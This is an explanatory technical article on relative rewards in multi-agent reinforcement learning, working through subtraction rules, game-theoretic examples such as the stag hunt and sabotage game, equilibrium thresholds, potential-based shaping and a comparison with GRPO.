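# Relative Rewards in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning

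## What is a relative reward?

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several computer programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. A relative reward is a training signal based on how one agent's reward compares with another's. For example, suppose two agents each receive a reward of 3. If each learns from its own reward, its training signal is 3. If the designer first subtracts the other agent's reward, the signal is 3 − 3 = 0, and it would also be 0 if both rewards were 300 or both were −300. Now suppose the first agent takes an action that lowers its own reward by 1 and the other's by 2, leaving them with 2 and 1. Both agents are worse off, but the first agent's training signal has risen from 0 to 1.

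An agent's raw reward is what the environment gives it before any comparison. Its shaped reward is the number it learns from. A relative reward is any shaped reward that depends on how an agent's raw reward compares with another agent's.

### Agents, games and equilibria

The textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) describes an agent as anything that takes in information about its environment and chooses actions that change it. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, often by giving each one a probability. After acting, the agent receives a number called the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over time. The algorithm has no other information about what the designer wants, so small changes to the reward can matter a lot.

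When several agents learn at once, each one's reward depends on what the others do. This makes the situation a game in the technical sense, which consists of a set of agents, a set of actions for each, and a rule that gives each agent a reward for every combination of actions. In a zero-sum game the rewards add up to zero for every combination. Chess is zero-sum if the winner gets +1, the loser −1, and both get 0 for a draw. A general-sum game puts no restriction on the total, so the agents can gain or lose together.

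Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) give the example of villagers who all log the same forest. Each profits from every extra tree, but the forest degrades if everybody cuts too many. With two villagers and invented numbers, the game might look like this (the first villager's raw reward stands first in each cell):

| | Second holds back | Second overcuts |
|---|---|---|
| **First holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
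| **First overcuts** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

The first villager gets a higher reward by overcutting, whatever the second does. Overcutting gives 4 instead of 3 if the second holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if the second overcuts. The same is true for the second villager, so both overcut and get 2, although both could have had 3. This is a social dilemma, a game in which each agent is tempted to act in a way that leaves everyone worse off if everyone does it. Both villagers overcutting is also a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no agent gains by changing its own strategy alone. A Nash equilibrium is stable, but it isn't necessarily a good outcome. Game theorists call this pattern of rewards the Prisoner's Dilemma.

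Reward shaping means changing the reward an agent learns from, either by adding a term to the raw reward or by replacing it. *ARMS* (Abboud and Gal, 2026) describes the usual purpose as speeding up learning. An agent that receives a signal only at the end of a long task has little to learn from, so designers also reward it for promising steps along the way. But the agent may then learn a different policy from the one the raw reward would have produced.

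Potential-based shaping avoids this risk. The designer assigns a number φ to every state of the environment and adds γφ(next state) − φ(current state) to the reward, where γ is the discount on later rewards. Discounting aside, an agent that gains reward by moving to a state with a high φ loses it on leaving, so it earns nothing extra by moving in a loop. Abboud and Gal cite earlier proofs that such shaping does not change a single agent's best policies or the Nash equilibria of several agents.

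Relative rewards carry no such guarantee in general. Abboud and Gal themselves prove a second result that helps show where the guarantee fails. If the other agents keep their policies and the environment involves no chance, a replacement reward preserves an agent's best responses as long as it ranks every possible course of play in the same order as the raw reward. In the opening example, the raw reward ranks the peaceful outcome (3 for the agent) above the harmful one (2). Subtracting the rival's earnings turns these into 0 and 1, which reverses the order. The proof then no longer applies, and an agent choosing between those two outcomes will choose differently.

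### The formulas

Most relative rewards in use are variants of one rule, which subtracts some share of the rival's raw reward:

shaped reward = own raw reward − κ × rival's raw reward

Each agent's reward is its own earnings minus the other's earnings multiplied by a weight, κ (kappa). Suppose one villager overcuts and earns 4, while the other holds back and earns 1. With κ = 0.5, the first receives a reward of 4 − 0.5 × 1 = 3.5 and the second receives 1 − 0.5 × 4 = −1. At κ = 0, each agent learns only from its own earnings. A negative κ would add a share of the other's earnings, which is close to what Willis and colleagues call a prosocial reward.

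Setting κ = 1 gives the full-difference reward, which is an agent's raw reward minus its rival's. The two villagers now receive +3 and −3. For any κ, the two shaped rewards add up to (1 − κ) times the sum of the raw rewards. At κ = 1 they therefore always add up to zero, which makes any two-agent game zero-sum.

Designers can apply the rule to the whole reward or to its parts. *Parametrized Deep Q-Networks Learning* (2018) applies it to the parts in a one-on-one video game fight. It computes the learner's gold minus the opponent's gold, the learner's health minus the opponent's health, and so on. The reward is a weighted sum of the changes in these statistics. *Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), also about one-on-one fights, subtracts the opponent's reward from the learner's to make the whole reward zero-sum.

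With more than two agents, a natural extension is to subtract the average reward of the others from each agent's own. If three agents earn 4, 3 and 2, their relative rewards are 4 − (3 + 2)/2 = 1.5, 3 − (4 + 2)/2 = 0 and 2 − (4 + 3)/2 = −1.5. These also sum to zero. But in a zero-sum game among three agents, two can still gain together. If the first two each earn 1 more while the third still earns 2, their relative rewards rise to 2 and 0.5, and the third agent's falls to −2.5.

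*Competitive Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Counterfactual Thinking* (2019) makes a group of agents compete using a weighted version of this rule, in which each agent receives (1 − α) times its own reward minus α times the average of the others' rewards. Dividing by (1 − α) gives the κ rule with κ = α/(1 − α) and doesn't change which policy is best. At α = 0.5, the reward is the full difference. At α = 0.75, κ is 3, so an agent would gain by giving up anything less than 3 of its own reward to lower the others' average by 1. Agents with α above 0.5 therefore put more weight on their competitors' rewards than on their own, but the paper mistakenly describes them as caring more about their own.

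A lower-reward penalty deducts only from the agent that earned less and leaves the other agent's reward unchanged. The deduction can grow with the gap between their rewards, as in one half of what economists call inequity aversion. If it equals half the gap, the villager who earned 1 when the other earned 4 receives 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.5, and the other keeps 4. The deduction can also be a fixed sum, regardless of the gap's size. If that sum is 2, the villager who earned 1 receives 1 − 2 = −1.

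Finally, a designer can add a bonus for finishing first. With a bonus of 2, the villagers receive 6 and 1. In the limiting case, only winning and losing affect the reward. OpenAI's *Competitive Self Play* reaches this case gradually. It first rewards simulated athletes for things like standing and moving forward, then reduces those rewards to zero.

For two agents, a fixed bonus for leading and a fixed penalty of the same size for trailing are nearly the same rule. Whenever one agent is ahead, the rewards under the two rules differ only by a constant, which gives neither agent a reason to act differently. The rules differ when the agents tie, because a tie gives an agent the same reward as trailing under the bonus but the same reward as leading under the penalty. A designer who wants agents to accept equality would therefore choose the penalty.

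The forest game shows how the rules compare across outcomes:

| Rule | Both hold back | Both overcut | One overcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw reward | 3, 3 | 2, 2 | 4, 1 |
| Subtraction, κ = 0.5 | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 | 3.5, −1 |
| Full difference, κ = 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 3, −3 |
| Penalty of half the gap | 3, 3 | 2, 2 | 4, −0.5 |
| Fixed penalty of 2 | 3, 3 | 2, 2 | 4, −1 |
| Bonus of 2 for finishing first | 3, 3 | 2, 2 | 6, 1 |

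Only subtraction affects the first two columns. Each villager's raw reward is 1 higher with a healthy forest than with a ruined one. This difference falls to 0.5 at κ = 0.5 and to 0 at κ = 1.

### Why designers use them

The most obvious reason to use relative rewards is to make agents compete. In many games the designer wants a program that beats its opponents, but the environment reports quantities such as gold, health or territory. Subtracting an opponent's quantity from the agent's own rewards the agent for being ahead. In a two-agent game, subtraction also makes the rewards zero-sum, which makes the game easier to analyse. Albrecht and colleagues explain that all equilibria of a two-agent zero-sum game give an agent the same expected reward, while those of a general-sum game may not. In their example, two agents earn 10 each if they pick the same action and nothing otherwise. Some equilibria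 of this game are worth 10 to each agent and another is worth only 5, so learners can settle on the worse one.

*Disc Game Dynamics* (2025) develops methods for zero-sum and constant-sum games and considers the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma as an example. Rewarding each player with the difference in total scores would make the methods applicable to that game, but the paper notes that it would also remove what makes the game strategically interesting.

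Subtraction can also cancel shared luck. Suppose a good growing season adds 5 to both villagers' earnings. An agent that learns from its raw reward may credit the gain to whatever it was doing. The full-difference reward removes all of the 5, and a reward with κ = 0.5 removes half. The benefit depends on how much of the luck is shared, because subtraction also adds the rival's private luck to the agent's signal. If both rewards are equally noisy, the full difference is less noisy than the raw reward only when the correlation between them exceeds 0.5. *From Absolute to Relative* (Niu, He and colleagues, 2026) discusses a similar comparison in language model training, where rewards rest on differences within a group of sampled answers, but those answers cannot harm one another. More seriously, subtraction cannot distinguish shared luck from damage the villagers cause together. If both lose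 5 because they ruined the forest, the full-difference reward removes that loss too.

Relative rewards can also close loopholes. *Gym-μRTS* (2021), which trains agents on a simple real-time strategy game, gives +10 for a win and −10 for a loss, but also +1 for each resource harvested and +4 for each combat unit produced. The paper acknowledges that an agent can collect more shaped reward by other means than winning. Two agents that never attacked each other and harvested 20 resources apiece would receive 20 each, twice the reward for a win. If each agent's reward were subtracted from the other's, both would receive 0. OpenAI (2018) said it subtracted the opposing team's average reward when training OpenAI Five, its program for the team game Dota 2, to keep the agents from finding "positive-sum situations".

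Whether a positive-sum situation is a loophole depends on the task. Only one team can win a game of Dota 2, so any arrangement that rewards both teams is an artefact of the rewards for gold and kills. In the forest, we hope the villagers find an arrangement that rewards them both.

### Difference rewards and relative value learning

Two other techniques have confusingly similar names. Difference rewards are used when every member of a team receives the same reward, so no member can tell how much its own actions contributed. An agent's difference reward is the team's reward minus the reward the team would have received if that agent had not acted (Chaput, Boissier and Guillermin, 2023, *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning of Multi-Agent Ethically-Aligned Behaviours*). The calculation does not use any rival's earnings. If two villagers together earn 6, and the second would have earned 4 alone,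 the first villager's difference reward is 6 − 4 = 2.

The incentives also differ. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) notes that any action which raises an agent's difference reward also raises the whole team's reward. This is because the subtracted term describes a world without the agent's action, so the agent cannot lower it, whereas an agent with a full-difference reward can lower the subtracted term by hurting its rival. The practical difficulty with difference rewards is working out what would have happened without the agent. Researchers often replace the agent's action with a default one and run the environment again. *Collaborative Multi-Agent Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning* (2026) uses a similar method for teams of language models, rerunning a turn of their discussion with one agent's message replaced by an empty one.

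Relative value learning compares the values of states for a single agent. Many learning algorithms estimate the value of each state, meaning the total reward an agent can expect from there on. *Relative Value Learning* (Höftmann, Robine and Harmeling, 2026) instead trains a network to estimate the difference in value between two states directly, and this method performed competitively with a standard algorithm on 49 Atari games. It is based on the observation that only differences in value matter for choosing an action. An agent should choose between states worth 110 and 107 just as it would between states worth 10 and 7, because subtracting 100 from both values leaves the difference unchanged. Subtracting a rival's reward is only sure to preserve the difference if the agent's actions can't affect that reward.

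## Which outcomes become stable when a rival's reward is subtracted?

In most games, an agent's actions affect its rival's reward, so subtracting that reward can make a good outcome unstable or a bad one stable. In small games, a few lines of algebra give the exact weight κ at which this happens.

### The average and the gap

Call the agent's raw reward a and its rival's b. Let m be their average, (a + b)/2, and let d be half the gap between them, (a − b)/2. Then a = m + d and b = m − d, so the subtraction rule becomes

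a − κb = (m + d) − κ(m − d) = (1 − κ)m + (1 + κ)d

If the agent earns 5 and its rival earns 1, then m = 3 and d = 2. At κ = 0.5, the left side is 5 − 0.5 = 4.5 and the right side is 0.5 × 3 + 1.5 × 2 = 4.5.

Raising κ shifts weight from the average to the gap. At κ = 0 both have weight 1. The gap has three times the weight of the average at κ = 0.5 and nineteen times at κ = 0.9. At κ = 1 the average drops out, so the agent is indifferent to changes that affect both rewards equally. Above 1 the average has negative weight, and the agent will give up some of its own reward to shrink the joint total. At κ = 1.5, an action that lowers the agent's reward by 1.2 and its rival's by 1 leaves the agent further behind but raises its shaped reward by −1.2 + 1.5 × 1 = 0.3.

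Reducing the weight on the agents' average reward matters most when both face a common danger. If a flood would reduce each agent's reward by 10, and either agent can prevent it by giving up some of its own reward, prevention is worth 20 to the pair. An agent that learns from its raw reward would give up as much as 10. An agent that subtracts a fraction κ of its rival's reward would give up at most 5 at κ = 0.5, at most 1 at κ = 0.9, and nothing at κ = 1.

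Some designers add a bonus proportional to the gap and leave the raw reward in place, which may look milder than subtraction. It is the same rule in a different form. With a bonus of w times the gap, the agent receives

a + w(a − b) = (1 + w)a − wb = (1 + w) × [a − (w/(1 + w))b]

The factor (1 + w) scales every reward equally, so it doesn't change which policy is best, though it may change how fast an algorithm learns. Dropping it leaves subtraction with κ = w/(1 + w). A bonus equal to the whole gap (w = 1) therefore corresponds to κ = 0.5, and w = 9 corresponds to κ = 0.9. No finite bonus reaches κ = 1, so the average always keeps some weight in this version.

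Game theorists have split games in this way for other purposes. *Engineering Cooperation in Two-Player Strategic Games* (Kalai and Kalai, 2010) expresses every two-player game as the sum of a team game, in which both players receive the average of their rewards, and a zero-sum game, in which each receives half its lead over the other. The paper builds on bargaining theories by Nash, Raiffa and Selten. *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2013) presents the full theory.

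*Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) applies the split to two hot-dog vendors. Each vendor chooses between the airport, which has 80 customers, and the beach, which has 200. If they choose the same place, they share the customers equally. The first vendor makes $3 per customer and the second makes $1.

| First vendor, second vendor | Profits | Team part | Zero-sum part |
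|---|---|---|---|
| Airport, airport | 120, 40 | 80, 80 | 40, −40 |
| Airport, beach | 240, 200 | 220, 220 | 20, −20 |
| Beach, airport | 600, 80 | 340, 340 | 260, −260 |
| Beach, beach | 300, 100 | 200, 200 | 100, −100 |

Each vendor earns more at the beach whatever the other does, so both go there and make $400 between them. If the second vendor went to the airport instead, it would earn $20 less and the first would earn $300 more, for a total of $680. When κ times the first vendor's profit is subtracted from the second's reward, this move lowers the second vendor's shaped reward by 20 + 300κ, which is 170 at κ = 0.5 and 320 at κ = 1. Adding just 7% of the first vendor's profit to the second's reward would be enough to make the second vendor choose the airport.

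In Kalai and Kalai's scheme, the players do whatever maximises their total payoff, and the zero-sum game only determines a side payment. Here the vendors would earn $600 and $80, and the first would then pay the second $160, leaving them with $440 and $240. An agent with a full-difference reward instead plays the zero-sum game itself, and the team part has no influence on what it does.

### When harm pays

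Two agents each choose to work or to sabotage the other. If both work, each gets a reward of 3. Sabotage lowers the saboteur's reward by 1 and the victim's by 2.

| | Second works | Second sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **First works** | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **First sabotages** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

With raw rewards, neither agent sabotages the other, because sabotage lowers the saboteur's own reward by 1. It also lowers the rival's reward by 2, so when κ times the rival's reward is subtracted, sabotage changes the saboteur's shaped reward by −1 + 2κ, whatever the other agent does. This change is positive when κ exceeds 0.5. Both agents therefore work and earn a raw reward of 3 each when κ is below 0.5, but sabotage each other and earn nothing when it is above 0.5.

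The table shows one agent's shaped reward in each case.

| κ | Both work | It alone sabotages | It alone works | Both sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.25 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

At κ = 0.75 the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent does better by sabotaging, although both would receive a higher shaped reward if both worked. At κ = 1 working together no longer gives a higher shaped reward, since the shaped reward is 0 whether both work or both sabotage. Someone who monitored only the shaped reward during training would see the same number before and after the agents destroyed everything they earned, while the raw rewards would show the collapse immediately.

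The threshold of 0.5 is the reward an agent gives up to harm its rival, divided by the reward the rival loses, and the same rule holds in any two-agent game. If an action lowers an agent's own reward by c and its rival's by h, it changes the agent's shaped reward by −c + κh, which is positive when κ exceeds c/h. An outcome stays a Nash equilibrium only if neither agent has an action that raises its shaped reward in this way. If c is zero, any positive κ makes the harm worthwhile.

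The rule also applies to actions that help the rival. If a deal would earn an agent 1 and its rival 3, it would change the agent's shaped reward by 1 − 3κ, so the agent rejects it once κ exceeds one third. Both agents then miss out on a gain, though neither loses anything it already had.

Karev (2024), in *How to study the evolution of parametrized games?*, quotes Morgan and Steiglitz, who in 2003 defined spite as the willingness to harm oneself in order to harm another more. They applied the subtraction rule to a whole table of rewards at once, and their "degree of spite" is the weight κ. Spite in this sense describes only what an agent does, not whether an agent trained this way comes to prefer others' losses for their own sake.

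The ratio of the saboteur's lost reward to the harm it causes also depends on the units. Multiplying all of one agent's raw rewards by ten changes nothing in an ordinary game, because the agent still ranks the outcomes in the same order. But if a rival subtracts those rewards from its own, the multiplication changes the rival's incentives. If the victim's rewards in the sabotage game were ten times larger, the harm would be 20 and sabotage would be worthwhile from κ = 0.05. Kalai and Kalai avoid the problem by assuming that both players measure their rewards in money. Game-playing agents with different kinds of score have no common unit, so the designer has to choose one.

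### Losing a good equilibrium

Unlike the sabotage game, the stag hunt has no action whose only purpose is to do damage. Two hunters can catch a stag together, but either can catch a hare alone. A hunter who goes after the stag without help gets nothing.

| | Second hunts stag | Second hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **First hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **First hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

With raw rewards, the game has two pure-strategy equilibria. If both hunters hunt the stag, switching to hares would lower a hunter's reward from 4 to 3. If both hunt hares, neither gains by trying for the stag alone. Both hunters prefer the first equilibrium, but hunting hares is safer.

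A hunter who switches from the stag to hares loses 1, and its partner loses 4. By the rule above, switching increases the hunter's shaped reward once κ exceeds 1/4. Calculating the shaped rewards directly gives the same threshold, since a hunter receives 4(1 − κ) if both hunt the stag, but 3 − κ × 0 = 3 if it switches to hares and leaves its partner with nothing. Above this threshold, the better equilibrium, where both hunt the stag, no longer exists. The hare equilibrium survives at every positive κ, because a hunter who left it would lose 3 without lowering its rival's reward.

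The stag becomes less attractive well before this point. Hunting the stag maximizes a hunter's expected shaped reward only if the other hunter does the same with probability at least 3/(4(1 − κ)). With raw rewards, a hunter needs to be 75% sure of its partner. At κ = 0.1 it needs to be 83% sure, at κ = 0.2 about 94%, and at κ = 0.25 completely sure. So a small weight that leaves both equilibria in place can still make the better one harder to reach.

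One relative agent is enough to cause the loss. If the first hunter has κ = 0.3 and the second learns from its raw reward, the first abandons the stag, and the second then does better by hunting hares too. In the sabotage game, by contrast, an agent with raw rewards keeps working even when its rival sabotages it.

The threshold depends on details that a designer may not think of as competitive. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) uses a stag hunt in which the abandoned hunter still earns 1. Desertion then reduces the partner's reward by 3 instead of 4, and the threshold rises from 0.25 to 0.33. At κ = 0.3, mutual stag hunting is stable in that version and unstable in the one above. No value of κ is safe in every environment. A safe weight has to be below the smallest ratio, among the available actions, of the reward an agent gives up to the harm it does to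 its rival, and in a complicated environment nobody is likely to know that ratio in advance.

### Threats lose their force

Agents that meet repeatedly can reward and punish each other, which can make cooperation stable even when it would not be in a single meeting. The standard example is the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, each agent cooperates or defects. They earn 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 5 and the other earns 0.

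In a single round, defection always earns more than cooperation, and subtracting the rival's reward widens the gap. Defecting against a cooperator gains 2 in raw reward and 2 + 3κ in shaped reward. Subtraction also increases the gain from overcutting in the forest game, from 1 to 1 + 2κ.

Now suppose the game continues indefinitely, with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that a reward one round later counts γ times as much as a reward now. Both agents play grim trigger, which means each cooperates until the other defects and then defects forever. Garrido-Merchán works out when this sustains cooperation with raw rewards, and subtracting the rival's reward changes only the numbers in the calculation.

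An agent that always cooperates receives 3(1 − κ) in every round, which is worth 3(1 − κ)/(1 − γ) in total. An agent that defects receives 5 − κ × 0 = 5 once. After that both defect, and it receives 1 − κ in every later round, for a total of 5 + γ(1 − κ)/(1 − γ). Cooperation is worth at least as much when

3(1 − κ) ≥ 5(1 − γ) + γ(1 − κ)

Collecting the terms in γ gives

γ ≥ (2 + 3κ)/(4 + κ)

Tit-for-tat is a milder rule, under which an agent copies the other's previous move. Garrido-Merchán points out that it requires more patient agents, because an agent can exploit it by alternating between defection and cooperation. The same substitution gives a threshold of (2 + 3κ)/(3 + 2κ).

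| κ | Lowest γ, permanent retaliation | Lowest γ, tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

We can treat γ as the chance that the game continues after each round. With raw rewards, permanent retaliation then works if the game lasts at least 2 rounds on average. The average must be at least 4.5 rounds at κ = 0.5 and 9.5 at κ = 0.75.

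As κ increases from 0 to 1, the gain from a single defection rises from 2 to 5, while the punishment shrinks. Moving from mutual cooperation to mutual defection lowers an agent's raw reward by 2 per round, but it lowers the shaped reward by only 2(1 − κ), which is zero at κ = 1.

At κ = 1, no threat, however complex, can sustain cooperation. An agent that defects in every round never earns less than its rival, so its shaped reward never falls below 0. Mutual cooperation gives each agent a shaped reward of exactly 0 per round. An agent that abandons cooperation and defects from then on therefore gains 5 in the first round and does at least as well as under cooperation in every later round, whatever the rival does.

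The folk theorem, one of the main results in the theory of repeated games, states roughly that if agents are patient enough, they can sustain any average rewards that leave each of them better off than the worst the others could force on it. The full-difference game has no such rewards. The worst a rival can force on an agent is 0, and the two agents' rewards always add up to 0, so they can't both be above 0.

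Garrido-Merchán warns that experiments on repeated dilemmas may measure the discount factor more than the learning algorithm, since the same game could have a cooperative equilibrium at γ = 0.6 but not at γ = 0.4. The subtraction weight κ creates the same problem. At γ = 0.6, permanent cooperation is worth 7.5 and defection 6.5 when κ = 0, but they are worth 3.75 and 5.75 when κ = 0.5. A researcher who found cooperation in the first case and defection in the second would have learned little about the algorithm.

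Even where cooperation is stable, agents may not learn it. They need some memory of earlier rounds to retaliate, but memory isn't enough. Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues (2024) note in *Best Response Shaping* that standard learners in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma usually end up defecting unconditionally, although tit-for-tat would serve them better. The thresholds show when subtraction rules out cooperation, but they are poor predictors of how often agents will learn to cooperate when cooperation is stable.

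Repetition can also prevent sabotage in the sabotage game. When κ is between 0.5 and 1, the threat of permanent sabotage keeps both agents working if γ is at least (2κ − 1)/(2 − κ). This threshold is only 0.4 at κ = 0.75, so fairly impatient agents could meet it. It rises to 0.73 at κ = 0.9 and is again 1 at κ = 1.

### More than two agents

With n agents, subtracting κ times the average of the others' rewards weakens the incentive to attack any one of them. If an agent pays c to cost a single rival h, the average falls by only h/(n − 1), so the attack pays only if

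κh/(n − 1) > c

If an action instead takes h from every rival, their average reward falls by the full h, so the action benefits the agent once κ exceeds c/h, however many agents there are. The values from the sabotage game, c = 1 and h = 2, give the following thresholds.

| Agents | Harm to one rival pays above | Harm to every rival pays above |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | κ = 0.5 | κ = 0.5 |
| 3 | κ = 1 | κ = 0.5 |
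| 5 | κ = 2 | κ = 0.5 |
| 11 | κ = 5 | κ = 0.5 |

As the middle column shows, a larger group makes relative rewards safe against feuds, but not against actions that harm every rival at once, such as polluting a shared water supply. In a group of eleven with κ = 0.75, no agent would spend 1 to reduce a single rival's reward by 2, but each would spend 1 to reduce all ten rivals' rewards by 2, which destroys 21 in total.

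The identity from the beginning of this section shows why. If M is the group's average reward and D is the agent's lead over that average, the shaped reward is (1 − κ)M + (1 + κ/(n − 1))D. In a large group, the extra weight on the agent's lead, κ/(n − 1), almost vanishes, but the weight on the group's average is still 1 − κ, the same as with two agents. At κ = 1, agents in a group of any size stop responding to losses they all share equally.

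The dilution also depends on subtracting an average. If the designer subtracts κ times the sum of the others' rewards, attacking one rival is again worthwhile when κ exceeds c/h, and harming all ten rivals in the group of eleven becomes worthwhile at κ = 0.05. If the designer subtracts only the highest rival's reward, an attack on the leader has its full effect, at least until someone else takes the lead.

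International relations scholars debated a closely related question in the early 1990s. Realists, who see world politics as a struggle among states with no authority above them, argued that states often refuse to cooperate because they fear that others will gain more. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, agreed that this concern obstructs cooperation between two states and can justify treating their situation as a Prisoner's Dilemma. The sabotage game likewise becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma when κ is between 0.5 and 1. Snidal also argued that relative gains matter much less when the original situation is not a Prisoner's Dilemma, and even less with more than two competitors.

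The worked games support these last two claims only in part. Neither the sabotage game nor the stag hunt starts as a Prisoner's Dilemma, yet in both the best outcome stops being stable at a moderate κ, because a player can harm its rival at little loss to itself. The claim about numbers holds when a player attacks one rival, but not when the harm hits everyone. Snidal's critics also objected to his assumptions. In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), Grieco argued that Snidal had avoided the realist case in his model. Grieco found a model by Powell more constructive, but thought it left out other reasons states care about relative gains.

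### Why potential-based shaping is safe

Many changes to a reward do not change the equilibria. The simplest is to add or subtract a term that the agent's own action cannot affect. *Decompositions of two player games* (2011) uses the term "passive game" for a game made up entirely of such rewards, and notes that adding one to a symmetric game does not change its Nash equilibria.

Potential-based shaping, which adds γφ(s′) − φ(s) for each move from state s to state s′, achieves the same result over a sequence of actions. Over a whole course of play, starting from state s₀, the additions are

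[γφ(s₁) − φ(s₀)] + γ[γφ(s₂) − φ(s₁)] + γ²[γφ(s₃) − φ(s₂)] + …

The term γφ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, as does every later term, so they all cancel and only −φ(s₀) is left. The agent cannot change where it started, so every policy gains or loses the same amount.

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that potential-based reward shaping leaves a single agent's best policies unchanged. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, extended the result to Nash equilibria. They hold the policies of all the other agents fixed. The remaining agent's total reward then shifts by −φ(s₀) whichever policy it follows, so its best responses stay the same. Since this is true for each agent, the original and shaped games have the same equilibria. The result holds however many agents receive the extra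 reward, and whether or not they use the same potential.

A relative reward subtracts κ times the rival's reward, which generally depends on what both agents do. In the sabotage game, the subtracted amount is 3κ if the agent works and κ if it sabotages a working rival. Nothing later cancels this difference, so the subtraction changes the problem the agents are solving. Garrido-Merchán makes the same point about generous rewards. If each agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma receives the sum of both rewards, mutual cooperation becomes the only equilibrium. That may be an improvement, but Garrido-Merchán insists that a designer should report it as a change to the problem, not as a faster way of solving it.

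A potential-based reward and a relative reward can be identical for most of a game. Suppose the potential is the agent's current lead, meaning its score so far minus its rival's, and ignore discounting. Each step then adds the change in the lead, which is also what a bonus of w = 1 times the gap would add. But *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2014) requires the potential to be 0 in any state that ends the game, so an agent that finishes with a lead of 1 has to give back 1 on the last step, while an agent with a relative reward keeps it. A designer who forgot this deduction would therefore have built a relative reward. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a slightly more general condition, that whatever remains at the end must not depend on the agent's actions.

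Lu and colleagues also proved a converse. If the added reward is not potential-based, there may be some game in which it changes the equilibria, though it need not change them in every game. With κ = 0.3, the sabotage game keeps its original equilibrium but the stag hunt does not. Without the theorem's guarantee, the designer has to check each game separately.

Devlin and Kudenko tested both kinds of reward on a small coordination game. The first of two agents chooses between a safe route worth 9 and a risky one. On the risky route, the agents earn 10 if they then pick the same action and −10 if they don't. Without shaping, the agents settled on the best outcome 72% of the time. A potential that favoured coordination raised this to 100%. A potential that favoured picking different actions reduced it to 0%, but the agents settled on the safe route, which is also an equilibrium of the original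 game, and never on the outcome worth −10. The researchers then tried an ordinary bonus, which gave the agents 30 for reaching that outcome without subtracting it later. With this bonus, the agents learned to take the risky route and pick different actions.

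## How do learning agents move once the reward is relative?

Learning agents may take a long time to reach an equilibrium, or never reach one. Most learning algorithms change a policy in many small steps, each toward actions that have recently earned more reward. Subtracting a rival's reward changes the direction of these steps.

### The gradient has two parts

A policy gradient method estimates how the agent's expected reward would change if its policy changed slightly, then moves the policy in the direction that increases it. Write E[a] for the agent's expected raw reward and E[b] for its rival's. Then

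gradient of E[a − κb] = gradient of E[a] − κ × gradient of E[b]

The agent takes both gradients with respect to its own policy, holding the rival's policy fixed. The first term is the gradient it would follow if it learned from its raw reward. The second measures how the agent's actions change the rival's reward. Because this term is subtracted, lowering the rival's reward counts as an improvement.

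In the sabotage game, suppose the agent works with probability p and its rival works with probability q. The agent's expected raw reward is p + 2q and the rival's is q + 2p. Raising p increases the agent's raw reward at a rate of 1 and the rival's at a rate of 2, so the gradient of the agent's shaped reward with respect to p is 1 − 2κ. At κ = 0.75 the gradient is −0.5, and the agent learns to sabotage. At κ = 0.3 it is 0.4, so the agent still learns to work, but the gradient is less than half as large as with raw rewards.

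If the two agents are in separate workshops, where neither can affect the other, the gradient of E[b] is zero and κ disappears from the calculation. The rival's reward is then a baseline, a number that an algorithm subtracts from the reward without changing what the agent is encouraged to do.

Baselines are harmless because of the way these algorithms estimate the gradient. They sample an action and multiply the reward that follows by the derivative of the logarithm of that action's probability. With two actions, this multiplier is 1/p if the agent works and −1/(1 − p) if it doesn't. Its average is

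p × 1/p − (1 − p) × 1/(1 − p) = 0

so subtracting the same number after either action changes nothing on average. If sabotage lowers the rival's reward, however, the subtracted number is smaller after sabotage than after work, and the algorithm credits sabotage with the difference. It does this without any representation of the rival. In tasks with many steps, the subtraction is harmless only if the agent's actions can't affect the rival's reward later on either.

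### Why comparing sampled answers is different

Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method for training language models, uses almost the same formula as the full-difference reward. The model writes several answers to one prompt, a grader scores each of them, and each answer's training signal is

(its score − the group's average score) / the standard deviation of the group's scores

Because the group's average includes the answer's own score, the numerator equals (G − 1)/G times the answer's lead over the average of the others, where G is the number of answers in the group. For example, if four answers score 1, 1, 0 and 0, the first has a lead of 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. The numerator is 3/4 of that, or 0.5, which equals the answer's score minus the group's average (1 − 0.5).

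Despite the resemblance, the method doesn't reward the model for harming anything. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) notes that such training typically treats each response as an independent episode with its own immediate reward. One answer can't lower another's score, so the average of the others is only a baseline. Without division by the standard deviation, the expected update points in the same direction as the gradient of the raw score. The division changes how much each prompt counts, but it doesn't let one answer influence another.

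All the answers come from the same model, so the average signal is zero however good the model becomes. The model still learns because the algorithm treats the other answers' scores as fixed and makes above-average answers more likely. The same is true of agents that learn by self-play from a full-difference reward.

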